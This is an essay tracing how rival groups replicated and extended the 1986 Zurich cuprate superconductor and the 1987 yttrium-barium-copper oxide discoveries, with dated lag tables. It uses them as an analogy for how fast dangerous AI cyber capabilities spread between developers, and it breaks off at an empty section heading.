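# How fast rival groups repeated the cuprate and iron-pnictide discoveries, and what this suggests about dangerous AI capabilities

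## Superconductors, and what it means to repeat a discovery

The history of superconductors, materials that carry electric current without resistance when cold enough, includes two unusually well-dated examples of how quickly other laboratories can repeat a discovery. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, physicists at IBM's research laboratory near Zurich, reported signs of superconductivity in a layered copper oxide, or cuprate, at a temperature well above the existing record. In 2008 Hideo Hosono's group in Japan drew wide attention to the iron pnictides, layered compounds of iron with arsenic or phosphorus. Both times, other groups repeated the result within months and extended it, and some overtook the discoverers.

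The length of that interval matters more when the discovery is dangerous. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was better than nearly all humans at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software first, but expected that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". This head start is very valuable if other developers need two years to build something as capable, but if they need only two months, most of the repairs will come too late.

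*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) had already described the general pattern in a theoretical model. Dangerous capabilities appear first at the developers that spend most on computing power, then spread as a given amount of computing achieves more. Before they spread, defenders can use the leading AI models to prepare. The paper mainly concerns the gap between large and small developers. Rivals of similar size, which most resemble the laboratories of 1986 and 2008, may close the gap much faster.

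### Resistance, and the thresholds at 23 and 77 kelvin

In an ordinary metal, moving electrons collide with defects in the crystal and with its vibrating atoms, and these collisions cause electrical resistance. Cooling reduces the vibrations but not the defects, so the resistance of gold falls and then levels off. The resistance of lead, however, vanishes at 7.2 kelvin (K). (The kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, −273 °C, and a kelvin is the same size as a Celsius degree.) A material superconducts, or loses its resistance, below its critical temperature, Tc. Hiroi (2026), in *Introduction to High-Temperature Superconductivity for Solid State Chemists*, explains that below Tc electrons travel in pairs, and a defect that would deflect a single electron hardly ever deflects a pair. Nobody can measure an exact zero, but experiments put the resistivity of a superconductor below a billionth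 of a billionth of copper's at room temperature.

Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in 1911, in mercury at about 4 K. By 1973 the highest known transition temperature had risen to only about 23 K, in a compound of niobium and germanium, and it stayed there for 13 years. Müller and Bednorz (1987), in *High-temperature superconductivity*, extended the trend of 1911 to 1973 in a straight line and found that it would reach 30 K only in 1990. Many physicists also believed in a theoretical ceiling somewhere between 30 and 40 K. A credible report of superconductivity far above 23 K was therefore news.

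The 77 K threshold had practical importance because nitrogen boils at that temperature. Every superconductor known by 1973 needed liquid helium in practice. Helium is expensive, boils at 4.2 K and absorbs very little heat as it evaporates. Cheaper coolants such as nitrogen absorb up to a hundred times as much. A superconductor that worked above 77 K would let engineers at least consider power lines that lose no energy, provided the material could also carry a large enough current.

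### Two tests

Laboratories usually look for zero resistance first, because it is simple to measure. Two contacts pass a current through the sample, and two more measure the voltage across part of it. If the voltage disappears while the current flows, the resistance appears to have disappeared too.

The other test is magnetic. In 1933 Walther Meissner and Robert Ochsenfeld found that a superconductor expels a magnetic field as it cools through its critical temperature, now called the Meissner effect. Zero resistance alone does not imply this effect. As *Superconductivity in a-MoGe thin films* (2024) explains, a material that was only a perfect conductor would trap whatever field it had cooled in. A superconductor expels a field applied either before or after cooling.

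A fall in resistance alone is weak evidence of superconductivity. In 2023, a group claimed that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, superconducts at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Other researchers reproduced the group's measurements but did not confirm the discovery. *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023) followed the published recipe closely and got the same odd electrical and magnetic behaviour, but the samples contained copper sulfide, an impurity whose crystal structure changes at around 375 to 400 K. Pure copper sulfide showed the same anomalies, while a sample of LK-99 without it was an extremely poor conductor and showed none. *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (0.9&lt;x&lt;1.1) containing Cu2S* (2023) also traced the sharp drop in resistance to the sulfide, and found no sample whose resistance reached zero.

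Even a reading of zero resistance can mislead. A thread of superconductor between the two voltage contacts brings the reading to zero even if the rest of the sample is a different material. In an uneven sample, the current may also bypass the region between the contacts, so the voltage drops with no superconductor present. *Zero resistance when metals mixed with insulators* (2025) reports false transitions in such a sample and therefore questions whether hydrogen-rich compounds superconduct under high pressure, though it allows that they may. *Hydride superconductivity* (2024) defends the claim that they do, partly on the grounds that different groups get matching results.

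Magnetic measurements help because their signal, unlike a resistance reading, grows with the volume of superconducting material. Hiroi's rule of thumb is that a sample should screen out a magnetic field from more than 10% of its volume, and expel a field already inside from at least a few per cent. These measurements can still mislead, because a superconducting skin can shield a whole sample and contamination can imitate the signal. Luo (2025), in *Hunting for Room Temperature Superconductors*, is stricter, asking for nearly complete expulsion and also for a jump in heat capacity at the critical temperature. The jump indicates that the electrons have changed state.

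This strictness is a response to earlier claims that failed. Luo counts dozens of claims of room-temperature superconductivity in the last fifty years, none of which another group could reproduce. Koichi Kitazawa, one of the Tokyo physicists who confirmed the Zurich result, called such materials "unidentified superconducting objects", because the initials, USO, spell the Japanese word for a lie. Bednorz and Müller (1987), in *Perovskite-Type Oxides*, recall knowing that many earlier reports could not be reproduced. When they wrote their first paper, they had resistance measurements but no magnetic ones, so they began its title with "Possible".

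Resistance often falls over a range of temperatures, which complicates every record in this field. The onset, where the fall begins, is at a higher temperature than the point where resistance reaches zero. Several of the famous figures from 1986 and 1987 are onsets. Hiroi argues that an onset should not count as a critical temperature, and gives the example of a mercury-based cuprate under pressure. Its widely cited record of 164 K was an onset, while later work found zero resistance at 153 K, at a lower pressure.

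### Four ways to arrive at the same result

"Repeating a discovery" can mean several things, depending on what the second group knew. The important knowledge is the recipe, meaning a material's composition and the procedure for making it, or an AI model's method, data and settings.

- Replication is repeating a result with its recipe in hand. Someone bakes a neighbour's cake from the neighbour's written instructions.
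- Rediscovery from a hint is reaching a result after learning that it exists, without getting the recipe. A baker hears that a café sells a good cake made without flour, and experiments until one works.
- Extension by substitution takes a known recipe and replaces one ingredient with a similar one. The baker uses oil where the instructions call for butter, and the cake comes out moister.
- Independent discovery is reaching a result without knowing that anyone else has it. Two bakers who have never heard of each other both find that beaten egg white makes a cake rise.

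Replication time mostly reflects how hard the work is to do. Independent discovery is evidence that the field was ready for the result, in which case the first group's silence would not have kept it from others for long. Rediscovery from a hint is harder to interpret, because it depends on how much the hint gives away.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent" of the way there (*Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, 1950). His main example was the atomic bomb. Once the world knew that a bomb was possible, he expected capable scientists anywhere to need only a few years to develop one.

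The figure is a guess, and the bomb is a poor test of it. Shapin (2021), in *Loose Talk*, agrees that the biggest secret came out at Hiroshima. But the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb four years later, also had design information from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and its scientists read a translation of the official American history of the project. Those four years therefore reflect both the knowledge that a bomb was possible and much of the information needed to build one.

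Wiener also describes something close to independent discovery. During the Second World War, the same type of equation came up in his own work and in at least two unrelated military projects. Secrecy kept the teams apart, so each had to find the solution on its own. He estimated that this lost them six months to a year, and probably more.

In the superconductor record, a result called "independent" can still depend on the original discovery. Müller and Bednorz wrote in 1987 that Bell Communications Research had "independently" found the same onset temperature, 98 K, as a group in Houston. The two groups may have worked independently of each other, but both reached 98 K after the Zurich paper had appeared.

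### Where the clock starts

A lag, the time between one group's result and another group's matching result, means little without a starting point. A group at the University of Tokyo was the first to confirm the Zurich work, in November 1986. That lag could be counted from September, which The Scientist's *On the crest of a superconductivity tsunami* gives as the date of publication, or from the earlier dates that come from Müller and Bednorz.

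| Starting point | Date | Lag until Tokyo's confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich sees the resistance drop | late January 1986 | nine to ten months |
| Zurich submits its paper | April 1986 | about seven months |
| The journal publishes it | September 1986 | about two months |

The two months roughly show how fast a good laboratory could work once the result was in print. The nine or ten months are closer to the lead, the period in which only the first group has the result. The count could arguably also start in the autumn of 1986, when the Zurich laboratory first detected the expulsion of a magnetic field and so had evidence from both tests.

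Outsiders usually see only announcements, and the gap between two announcements can be a bad guide to the lead. If only two groups are involved, then:

gap between announcements = lead + second group's silence − first group's silence

Suppose the first group announces its result after six months, and the second gets the same result two months later and announces it a month after that. The first group's lead was eight months, but the announcements are three months apart. Announcement dates can also overstate a lead. If the second group says nothing for a year, the first group's lead will look a year longer than it was. In an open field such as superconductivity in 1987, where priority goes to whoever publishes first, a group that stays silent for long risks losing priority. A company with a dangerous AI system has more reason to keep quiet, so its public dates are less reliable.

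### The same event in AI

In AI, the equivalent of confirming a superconductor is a second developer's system passing the same test or doing the same task as the first. Companies' announcements seldom provide this evidence directly. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In September, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and that it would at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. Both statements describe strong hacking ability, but the first counts flaws and the second rates a model on OpenAI's own scale, so the five months between them are not a useful measure of the lag between the two developers.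 To measure that lag, someone would have to give both models the same software to attack, with the same tools and the same amount of human help, and record when each developer first had a model that succeeded.

Some AI results come with a test almost as clear as the Meissner effect. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post on attacks against cryptography, gives the example of HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The attack on a weakened version of HAWK runs in a few hours, and anyone with the code can check that it recovers secret keys and signs messages they choose. A result on AES, a widely used cipher, is harder to check because it only speeds up an attack. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem is the right one to prove.

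Benchmark scores are more like resistance readings. They are quick to take, and a sudden change can have a mundane cause, such as test questions leaking into the training data. They also raise the problem of the onset, since a model can be described as able to do a task whether it succeeds once in fifty attempts or every time. Any measurement of the lag between two developers has to use the same success rate and the same starting point for both.

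## How the first copper-oxide result was noticed and confirmed in 1986

The search that led to the cuprates began at IBM's Zurich laboratory in 1983. Müller, who as an IBM Fellow could choose his own research, asked Bednorz to help him look for superconductivity in oxides. Work on metallic compounds had failed to raise the superconducting transition temperature above 23 K.

Oxides looked like poor candidates, because few of their electrons are free to carry current. Even so, two of them, a lithium titanium oxide and a barium lead bismuth oxide, superconduct at about 13 K. The standard theory of superconductivity shows why this was encouraging. It gives roughly

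kTc = 1.13 ħω exp(−1/NV)

where k and ħ are constants, ω is a typical frequency of the crystal's vibrations, N measures how many electrons can take part, and V is the strength with which the vibrations bind electrons into pairs. Tc is very sensitive to the product NV: raising it from 0.25 to 0.35 roughly triples Tc. Since N is small in these oxides, a Tc of 13 K meant that V had to be large. Bednorz and Müller wanted an oxide in which it was larger still.

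Bednorz and Müller concentrated on nickel and copper. Some ions of these metals distort the cage of oxygen atoms around them (the Jahn–Teller effect), and Müller expected that an electron carrying such a distortion with it would interact strongly with the crystal. It is unclear whether this is why the cuprates superconduct. Chu (2017) wrote in *The Search for Higher Tc in Houston* that there was still no commonly accepted theory of them three decades later. Other laboratories could still repeat the discovery because they needed only the composition.

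Bednorz and Müller spent two years testing oxides without finding a superconductor. They started with lanthanum nickel oxide, then replaced some of the nickel with aluminium, and then some of the lanthanum with yttrium. For much of this time Bednorz had to take his measurements in the evening, on another group's equipment. In their Nobel lecture, the two recall that by 1985 they wondered whether the material they were looking for existed.

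Late that year, Bednorz read an article by three French chemists, Claude Michel, L. Er-Rakho and Bernard Raveau, about an oxide of barium, lanthanum and copper. They were interested in catalysis and had measured its conductivity between 300 and −100 °C, far too warm to see superconductivity. Other chemists had studied layered copper oxides related to the first cuprate superconductor as possible catalysts since 1973, but apparently nobody had looked for superconductivity in them.

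Bednorz made a series of samples in a single day. He left them for some weeks, first for a visit by IBM's director of research and then for a long holiday. In mid-January 1986 he cooled one of them, and its resistance fell by half at 11 K. Within two weeks, he and Müller had changed the composition and heat treatment so that the drop began at 35 K. They date the discovery to 27 January.

They found the superconductor partly by luck. They were trying to make the French compound, which does not superconduct, but their chemical method produced a mixture instead, and a different compound in it was the superconductor.

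### From the resistance drop to the magnetic proof

Before publishing, Bednorz and Müller looked for explanations other than superconductivity, such as a change from one metallic state to another. But when they passed a larger current through the material, its resistance began to fall at a lower temperature, as it would in superconducting grains with weak links between them.

Bednorz and Müller decided to publish without waiting for their magnetometer to arrive. They asked Bednorz's manager, Eric Courtens, who was on the editorial board of *Zeitschrift für Physik*, to handle the paper. By their own account, he needed some persuading. The journal received the paper on 17 April, according to *Two decades on* (Durrani, 2006), and published it in September.

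While they waited for the magnetometer, the two physicists varied the amount of barium and compared crystal structure with resistance to find out which compound in the mixture was responsible. The evidence pointed to lanthanum copper oxide, La2CuO4, with barium in place of some of the lanthanum. When the magnetometer was ready in September, Bednorz and Masaaki Takashige, a visitor from Japan, practised on lead, a known superconductor, before measuring their own samples. Every sample whose resistance dropped also began to repel a magnetic field, at a slightly lower temperature. Physics Today's *Superconductivity seen above the boiling point of nitrogen* (1987) reports that by mid-October the Zurich group had both the magnetic evidence and the composition and structure of the superconductor. This was almost nine months after the first good resistance curve.

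### Few readers, and fewer believers

The September paper drew very little attention at first. Gwynne (1987), in *Early Citations Mark 1987 Nobel*, reported from a citation database that other papers had cited it only once by the end of 1986 and five times in January and February 1987. They cited it 29 times in March 1987 alone, and The Scientist counted nearly 1,000 citations by the end of March 1988.

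Citation counts somewhat exaggerate the neglect, because a group that repeats the experiment is not counted until its own paper is in print. At least three groups had repeated the result by the end of 1986. But the people involved also remember a lack of interest. Tanaka (2011), in *The History of ISTEC*, calls the journal rather obscure and says that most researchers missed the paper. Chu blames the many earlier false alarms and says the modest title also contributed. Many of the leading specialists were also busy with a different class of superconductors and preparing for a conference on them in India in January.

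Some who read the paper rejected it. Douglas Finnemore, a physicist at Iowa State University, recalls in Time's *Superconductors!* (1987) that his group "held a meeting and decided there was nothing to it." This was not an unreasonable conclusion to draw from resistance measurements on a mixture of compounds.

When Bednorz and Müller began giving talks that autumn, they found their audiences sceptical, even though they could now show the Meissner effect. The only encouraging response they mention from outside IBM in this period came in November from Werner Buckel, president of the European Physical Society, to whom Müller had sent a preprint. The Meissner results did not appear in a journal until 1987, so most other physicists could not yet have read them, and it is hard to know how many would have accepted them.

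Expectations were low in Japan too. Early in November 1986, a review committee advised the education ministry to stop funding its programme on new superconducting materials when the first term ended the following March. Soon afterwards, a group in that programme confirmed the Zurich result.

### Tokyo, November 1986

Shoji Tanaka's group at the University of Tokyo was well prepared. It had worked on barium lead bismuth oxide for about ten years, knew how to make ceramic samples, and had owned a sensitive magnetometer since 1983. According to Tanaka (1987), in *Research on High-Tc Superconductivity in Japan*, the group began the experiment on 6 November and saw a strong magnetic response starting at about 30 K on 13 November.

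Tanaka's later accounts differ slightly. In 2011 he remembered hearing the news by telephone on 12 November, but in a lecture abstract, *Early High Tc Activity in Japan*, he put the start of the work in late October. The dates he gave in 1987 are probably the most reliable, since he gave them only a year after the events and published the magnetic measurement with its date. By all of these accounts, the experiment took less than about three weeks.

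The weak response showed that only a small part of the sample was superconducting. On 14 November Tanaka told his laboratory that he was convinced, though the others had doubts. Two days later, Hidenori Takagi told him "It is 2-1-4", meaning the ratio of lanthanum (with some barium) to copper to oxygen in La2CuO4.

The Zurich group had identified the same compound about a month earlier but had not yet published the result. The Tokyo group was replicating the September paper, but Müller and Bednorz accept that it worked out the structure independently. The Tokyo group identified the compound ten days after starting its experiment. The Zurich group, which had no magnetometer until September, had needed more than eight months.

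News spread first within Japan. On 19 November Tanaka gave a short talk at a seminar in Ajiro organised by the theorist Hidetoshi Fukuyama. Fukuyama recalls in *Superconductivity Research in Japan* that a change in the programme had made room for the talk. Several other Japanese groups started work on the material immediately afterwards. Tanaka's group submitted its first paper on 22 November, and the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* reported the result on 28 November. Bednorz and Müller learned from the newspaper's international edition that another laboratory had confirmed their work.

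### Boston, 4 and 5 December

The news became public in the United States at a Materials Research Society meeting in Boston. Koichi Kitazawa of the Tokyo group had gone there to speak about barium lead bismuth oxide, and Tanaka says the group had not planned to present the new result.

On 4 December Paul Chu of the University of Houston gave a talk on the same bismuth oxide. At the end he showed his own resistance measurements, which supported the Zurich group. Kitazawa, who had spoken earlier in the session, then told the audience that Tokyo had magnetic evidence as well. Theodore Geballe of Stanford University invited Kitazawa to give a proper report in the session he was chairing the next day. That evening, Tanaka told Kitazawa by telephone that the Tokyo group had made pure samples of the superconducting compound, and that one had zero resistance up to 23 K.

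Kitazawa gave his talk on 5 December. The following week he received the group's new preprint by fax and gave seminars at Bell Labs and Stanford. The preprint soon reached the major American laboratories. Bednorz and Müller noticed that colleagues who had ignored their work were suddenly paying attention. In *The route to high temperature superconductivity in transition metal oxides*, Bussmann-Holder and Müller (2010) call the confirmation by other groups the real breakthrough.

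Physicists may have trusted the result because a second laboratory had reproduced it. But the Tokyo group also had better evidence than the published Zurich paper, including magnetic measurements and a pure sample. Both the replication and the better evidence probably mattered, but because they arrived together, it is unclear from the record which mattered more.

### Houston and Brock

Chu read the Zurich paper on 8 November, two days after Tanaka's group had begun its experiment, and thought his group's experience with oxides would let it do better. The group repeated the result without needing Tokyo's confirmation, before its Thanksgiving party at around 27 November. Chu wrote to Bednorz and Müller on 3 December, and when Müller telephoned a week later, Chu said he was confident of reaching 77 K. Müller later admitted he had thought this too optimistic.

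Houston's confirmation was weaker than Tokyo's, because Chu showed only resistance measurements in Boston. But his laboratory could also squeeze samples, and under pressure the onset temperature rose above 40 K by mid-December. In the last week of the month it reached 52 K, at around 12,000 times atmospheric pressure. This suggested replacing lanthanum with a smaller atom to squeeze the crystal from within, which led to YBCO.

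A much less prominent team was only a few weeks behind. F. P. Koffyberg, F. S. Razavi and B. Mitrović, three professors at Brock University in Ontario, began work when classes ended for Christmas and had proof of superconductivity by 22 December, from both resistance and magnetic measurements. This account comes from Brock University's *The first Canadian high-Tc superconductor* (1987), a press release of 19 January. It needs some caution, because it dates the Zurich paper to December and gives a critical temperature of about 80 K, which is implausible for the barium compound. The speed is easier to believe, because other groups worked just as fast.

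### Strontium

The first improvement on the Zurich material came from using strontium instead of barium. The two elements are chemically similar, but strontium fits the crystal better because its ion is almost exactly the same size as the lanthanum ion it replaces. By the end of December, three groups had separately reported that strontium raised the critical temperature to about 40 K.

- In Tokyo, Tanaka's group and that of Kazuo Fueki made both a strontium and a calcium version on 22 December.
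- At Bell Labs in New Jersey, Cava, Van Dover and colleagues, in *Bulk superconductivity at 36 K in La1.8Sr0.2CuO4*, found a sharp transition at 36.2 K. Their sample expelled 60 to 70% as much magnetic field as an ideal superconductor would, so they could put "bulk" in their title where the Zurich group had put "possible".
- In Beijing, Zhao Zhongxian's team at the Institute of Physics measured an onset of 48.6 K with strontium and 46.3 K with barium, according to Xiong, Gu and He (1989), in *Research in China on High Tc Superconductors*. Some barium samples even showed signs of zero resistance near 70 K, but the effect weakened after a few days in air.

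These temperatures are not a ranking of the three laboratories, because Beijing's are onsets. The gain from strontium there was only about 2 K.

In Zurich, Bednorz and Müller say they had just begun experiments with strontium and calcium, an idea they call obvious, when they read the news from Tokyo. Their strontium samples also approached 40 K. Four laboratories therefore took the same step in about five weeks.

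The four groups were not fully independent. Each had the Zurich recipe, and chemists routinely try swapping an element for its neighbour in the periodic table. Kitazawa had also lectured at Bell Labs in the second week of December, but Tokyo did not make its strontium compound until 22 December, so he could have passed on at most a plan. The four results are good evidence that the next step was easy to see once the recipe was out, but weaker evidence that anyone else was close to finding the first cuprate, because all four groups started from the same paper.

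The work with strontium also shows that the discoverers gained little from their lead. Nobody outside IBM repeated their result for about ten months, but they spent most of that time establishing that it was real. When they turned to improving the material, their rivals were about to do the same.

### Where the time went

In the table, discovery is 27 January 1986, submission is 17 April and publication is taken as mid-September. The last column counts from 28 November, when the newspaper reported the confirmation from Tokyo.

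| Result | Date in 1986 | Since discovery | Since submission | Since publication | Since news of the confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo sees the magnetic response | 13 November | 9½ months | 7 months | 2 months | 15 days before |
| Houston repeats the resistance drop | by about 27 November | 10 months | 7 months | 2½ months | about a day before |
| Brock passes both tests | by 22 December | 11 months | 8 months | 3 months | 24 days |
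| Tokyo makes the strontium version | 22 December | 11 months | 8 months | 3 months | 24 days |
| Beijing reaches 48.6 K with strontium | December | 10 to 11 months | 7½ to 8½ months | 2½ to 3½ months | up to a month |
| Bell Labs reports strontium | by 31 December | 11 months | 8½ months | 3½ months | about a month |

The Tokyo group made its magnetic measurement 290 days after the discovery. Bednorz and Müller spent the first 80 days checking their result and writing the paper. The journal then took about 150 days to publish it, and about 50 more passed before the Tokyo group began its experiment, which took seven days.

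For more than seven months, the main obstacle to repeating the result was that it was not in print. After that, replication depended mostly on who read the paper and took it seriously. The Tokyo and Houston groups started within days of each other in early November, before anyone had confirmed the result, and each finished in under three weeks. Finnemore's group had the same paper but did not think the experiment was worth doing. For groups like his, Tokyo's confirmation removed the reason to wait. According to Physics Today, nearly everyone with experience in superconductivity dropped other work after the reports of late December.

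The Beijing group fits this account less well. Zhao had the paper in September and thought its ideas reasonable, but his team did not get its results until December. Organising the team may have taken much of that time, or the experiments may have been harder to do in Beijing. Xiong and colleagues do not say when they began.

These figures are also biased, since a laboratory that tried and failed would have had little reason to announce it. The average time to repeat the result was probably longer than the one to three weeks that the successful groups needed. Still, Brock's three professors repeated the result over a Christmas break, which suggests that the work did not require a large or famous laboratory.

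*High-temperature superconductivity in metal-oxide ceramics* (Vigman, 1987) counts four groups that had announced superconductivity in the barium, strontium or calcium compounds by January 1987. When Chu's group and its partners in Alabama announced superconductivity at a far higher temperature in February, Physics Today found other physicists less sceptical than usual, even though the group was keeping the composition secret.

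## How rival groups reached 90 kelvin before the recipe was published

On 16 February 1987, Chu's group in Houston and its partners at the University of Alabama in Huntsville announced that they had a material that superconducted above 90 K. They withheld its composition until their paper appeared in *Physical Review Letters* on 2 March. Until then, very few physicists knew what the material was, and other laboratories were supposed to have only a hint of the composition.

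This episode comes close to testing how much a hint helps rival groups. The test is imperfect because many laboratories were already working on close relatives of the secret compound, and a newspaper printed its ingredients five days before the journal did.

### From pressure to yttrium

Chu's group wanted to imitate high pressure by using smaller atoms. Replacing barium with strontium had raised the critical temperature, but replacing it with calcium, which is smaller still, lowered it. The other large metal atom left to replace was lanthanum, and yttrium is smaller and chemically similar.

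It is unclear who first thought of yttrium. In *Hor v. Chu*, the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas set out two accounts after a trial in January 2014. Chu produced a calendar on which he had written "complete replacement of La by smaller Y, Yb Lu" on 18 December 1986. He said he learned the next day that the laboratory had no yttrium. Pei-Herng Hor, a member of his group, testified that he had proposed yttrium himself in early January, at a meeting Chu did not attend. Maw-Kuen Wu, who led the Alabama group, was there. The court found the documents inconclusive. Chu remained the sole named inventor because Hor and his colleague Ruling Meng could not prove their case to the standard patent law requires.

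Whoever first thought of trying yttrium, Chu listed it in a patent disclosure he wrote on 9 January. His attorneys filed an application on 12 January, 17 days before Wu reported that an yttrium compound worked. Chu's group in Houston ordered its own yttrium only on the day of the filing, so Wu made the first attempt in Huntsville.

Riordon's 2003 retrospective, *Superconductivity at 93K in a New Mixed-Phase Y-Ba-Cu-O Compound System*, dates Wu's measurement to 27 January. Wu telephoned Chu on 29 January, the date J. Graeme Duthie gives for the discovery in a letter to The Scientist objecting that Chu got the credit. The lags below therefore start from 29 January and could be two days too short.

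Low-temperature laboratories seldom calibrated their thermometers above 25 K, so Wu and his students checked the reading by replacing the liquid helium in their apparatus with liquid nitrogen, at 77 K. The sample was still superconducting. They made a second sample in case an impurity had caused the effect, and it behaved the same way. Wu took a sample to Houston on 30 January, and Hor's tests there confirmed the result. According to Hor and Meng, Meng had tried to make the compound in Houston the night before, from formulas Hor wrote down for her, and had failed.

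The reasoning for using yttrium was faulty, as Physics Today's *Bell Labs Wins Long-Running Patent Battle over High-Tc Superconductor* (2000) notes. The group had meant yttrium to replace lanthanum in the 2-1-4 compound, but the ingredients instead formed a mixture of a green insulator and a black superconductor with a different structure. As in Zurich a year earlier, the superconductor was a by-product of an attempt to make something else.

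### The announcement and the silence

The journal received the group's two papers on 6 February, and Chu filed another patent application the same day. *Bednorz and Muller Win Nobel Prize for New Superconducting Materials*, from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), reports that Chu announced the result only after the journal had accepted the paper. The National Science Foundation, where he then had a temporary post, made the formal announcement, which gave a highest onset temperature of 92 K, according to Physics Today. Time's *Superconductivity Heats Up*, however, reported that the Houston laboratory had reached 98 K.

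The discoverers followed their patent attorney's advice to leave the composition out of their press releases and send no preprints to colleagues. They had already applied for a patent on yttrium compounds, so what they still had to protect was most likely the black compound itself. They had made it only as part of a mixture and did not know its formula, and the Houston laboratory lacked the x-ray equipment to determine it. A rival with the recipe could have identified the compound and applied for a patent on it first.

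Few people doubted the result for long. The group had sent a sample to Los Alamos National Laboratory, where James Smith and his colleagues used a sensitive magnetometer to confirm that it expelled a magnetic field. But Chu told Riordon that he had feared his career would end if the result was an artefact, and that he had asked his former students more than once whether anything except superconductivity could produce the same effect.

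The sample also led to a rumour that the new superconductor "looked green". The sample did look green, but the rumour was misleading because the green part was the insulator.

According to Time, rivals thought they could easily guess the composition, and went to work. Donald Ginsberg, a physicist at the University of Illinois, bought an air mattress and an alarm clock for the nights ahead. The rivals' confidence was reasonable because they knew that the material was an oxide, and Chu's 26 January paper on the effect of pressure could have led them to try smaller atoms. Most also knew how to make such compounds by grinding metal oxides and carbonates together, pressing the powder into pellets and baking them at around 900 to 1,100 °C.

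### Tokyo, Beijing and Bellcore

Three groups reported superconductivity at about 90 K before the journal published the recipe.

| Group | Date in 1987 | Since Wu's call on 29 January | Since the announcement | What it could have known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kagoshima, University of Tokyo | announced 21 February | 23 days | 5 days | that a superconductor above 90 K existed |
| Zhao, Beijing | in print 25 February | 27 days | 9 days | the same |
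| Bellcore | measured 25 February | 27 days | 9 days | the same, and the ingredients |

The first two dates are announcements, so the results themselves came earlier, by an unknown number of days.

The Tokyo result is the hardest to assess. Kagoshima worked in a different department from Tanaka, whose group had confirmed the Zurich discovery in November. Kagoshima also kept his composition secret, so other physicists could not check at the time whether he had the same compound. Tanaka's group had needed seven days to make and test the Zurich material, even with the recipe. Five days from only a hint would have been very fast, and Kagoshima may well have started before the announcement.

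On 3 January, before Wu's discovery, researchers at Bell Communications Research (Bellcore) prepared five samples with different proportions of yttrium and barium. X-rays showed that the samples were mixtures, and magnetic measurements suggested that they were very likely not superconducting. The samples probably contained too little of the black compound to give a clear magnetic signal. The researchers did not pursue them further until 25 February, when news of the composition arrived from China. They then measured the samples' resistance and found a superconducting transition at 91 K in two of the five. *Physical Review Letters* received their paper two days later.

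Bellcore's samples are the best evidence that someone else would soon have found YBCO without any hint from Houston. Its researchers had chosen yttrium 26 days before Wu's call, when the only known high-temperature superconductors contained lanthanum. If they had measured the resistance in January, they would probably have made the discovery first. Bednorz had also come close, telling AIP that he "easily missed" the 90 K superconductor, which needs copper, because he had tried yttrium with nickel in his early search.

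But Bellcore's discovery was not independent, although Müller and Bednorz described it that way. Bellcore chose the ingredients on its own but made the decisive measurement only after the news from China.

For Bellcore and Tanaka's group, learning which elements the material contained helped much more than knowing that it existed. For nine days after the announcement, Bellcore's researchers could have known that a 90 K superconductor existed. They had one in their laboratory but did not test it until the day they learned that yttrium was an ingredient. Tanaka's group, as well prepared as any in the world, also passed 90 K only after it heard about the Chinese work.

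Once a group had those names, it did not need the right proportions. The Alabama group made some of the superconductor with the wrong proportions, and two of Bellcore's five mixtures worked. The discoverers were therefore keeping only a few names secret, and a single newspaper report was enough to reveal them.

### How independent was Beijing?

That report appeared in the *People's Daily* on 25 February. It described superconductivity at up to 100 K in an oxide of yttrium, barium and copper, which Zhao Zhongxian's team had made at the Institute of Physics in Beijing. The Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *High-Temperature Superconductors* (2019) states that the institute's scientists "independently discovered" this family of superconductors and won a first prize in China's national science awards for it in 1989.

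The Beijing team very probably did not have Houston's recipe, which was still unpublished. It also had its own reason to look for higher temperatures, because some of its barium samples had shown signs of superconductivity near 70 K in December. Anyone who had followed Chu's work on pressure could have reasoned about smaller atoms as he did, and Bellcore had arrived at yttrium without knowing of his plans.

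It is much less certain that the team was unaware of the announcement. Houston's 90 K result had been public for nine days when the newspaper report appeared, long enough for a team that already made similar oxides to try several elements. The academy published the Bulletin article itself, in an issue celebrating its seventieth anniversary, and the article gives no date for the first successful sample. A prize does not show whether the team knew of Houston's result either.

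A laboratory record from before 16 February would show that Zhao's team made the discovery independently. Without one, it is safer to call it a rediscovery from a hint. It was still impressive, because the team appears to have found the ingredients itself, while Tanaka's group and Bellcore did not recognise the yttrium compound as a 90 K superconductor until they heard from China.

### Yttrium or ytterbium

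According to a well-known story, the manuscript sent to *Physical Review Letters* listed ytterbium (Yb) instead of yttrium (Y), and Chu corrected it shortly before publication. Some physicists suspected the error was a trap for anyone who leaked the paper. Chu reportedly called it a typing error.

A bibliographic database may contain a trace of this. Its entry for *Superconductivity at 93 K* (1987) has "Yb" in both the full title and the abstract, although the keywords include yttrium compounds. When Physics Today quoted the abstract from the journal in April 1987, it had "Y". The database may have kept an uncorrected version, but a cataloguer could also have made the mistake. Such slips were easy to make. The same Physics Today article repeatedly calls the new compound "Y-La-Cu-O", with lanthanum in place of barium.

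Even if the manuscript did contain the error, it is unclear whether it was deliberate. Ytterbium would have made a plausible false lead because it is magnetic, and Hor argued in court that no specialist in December 1986 would have expected a magnetic element to produce a superconductor. But Chu's calendar entry of 18 December lists ytterbium beside yttrium, so he was apparently considering both, and someone could have accidentally swapped them in a draft. The group's patent application of 6 February described the yttrium compound correctly.

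Ytterbium would have made a poor trap, because the ytterbium version of the compound also superconducts above 90 K, as several groups knew by the middle of March. Someone who followed the false recipe could have ended up with a new superconductor. If the manuscript did name ytterbium, this is weak evidence that Beijing's result did not come from a leaked copy, because the *People's Daily* named yttrium.

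### Finding the black compound

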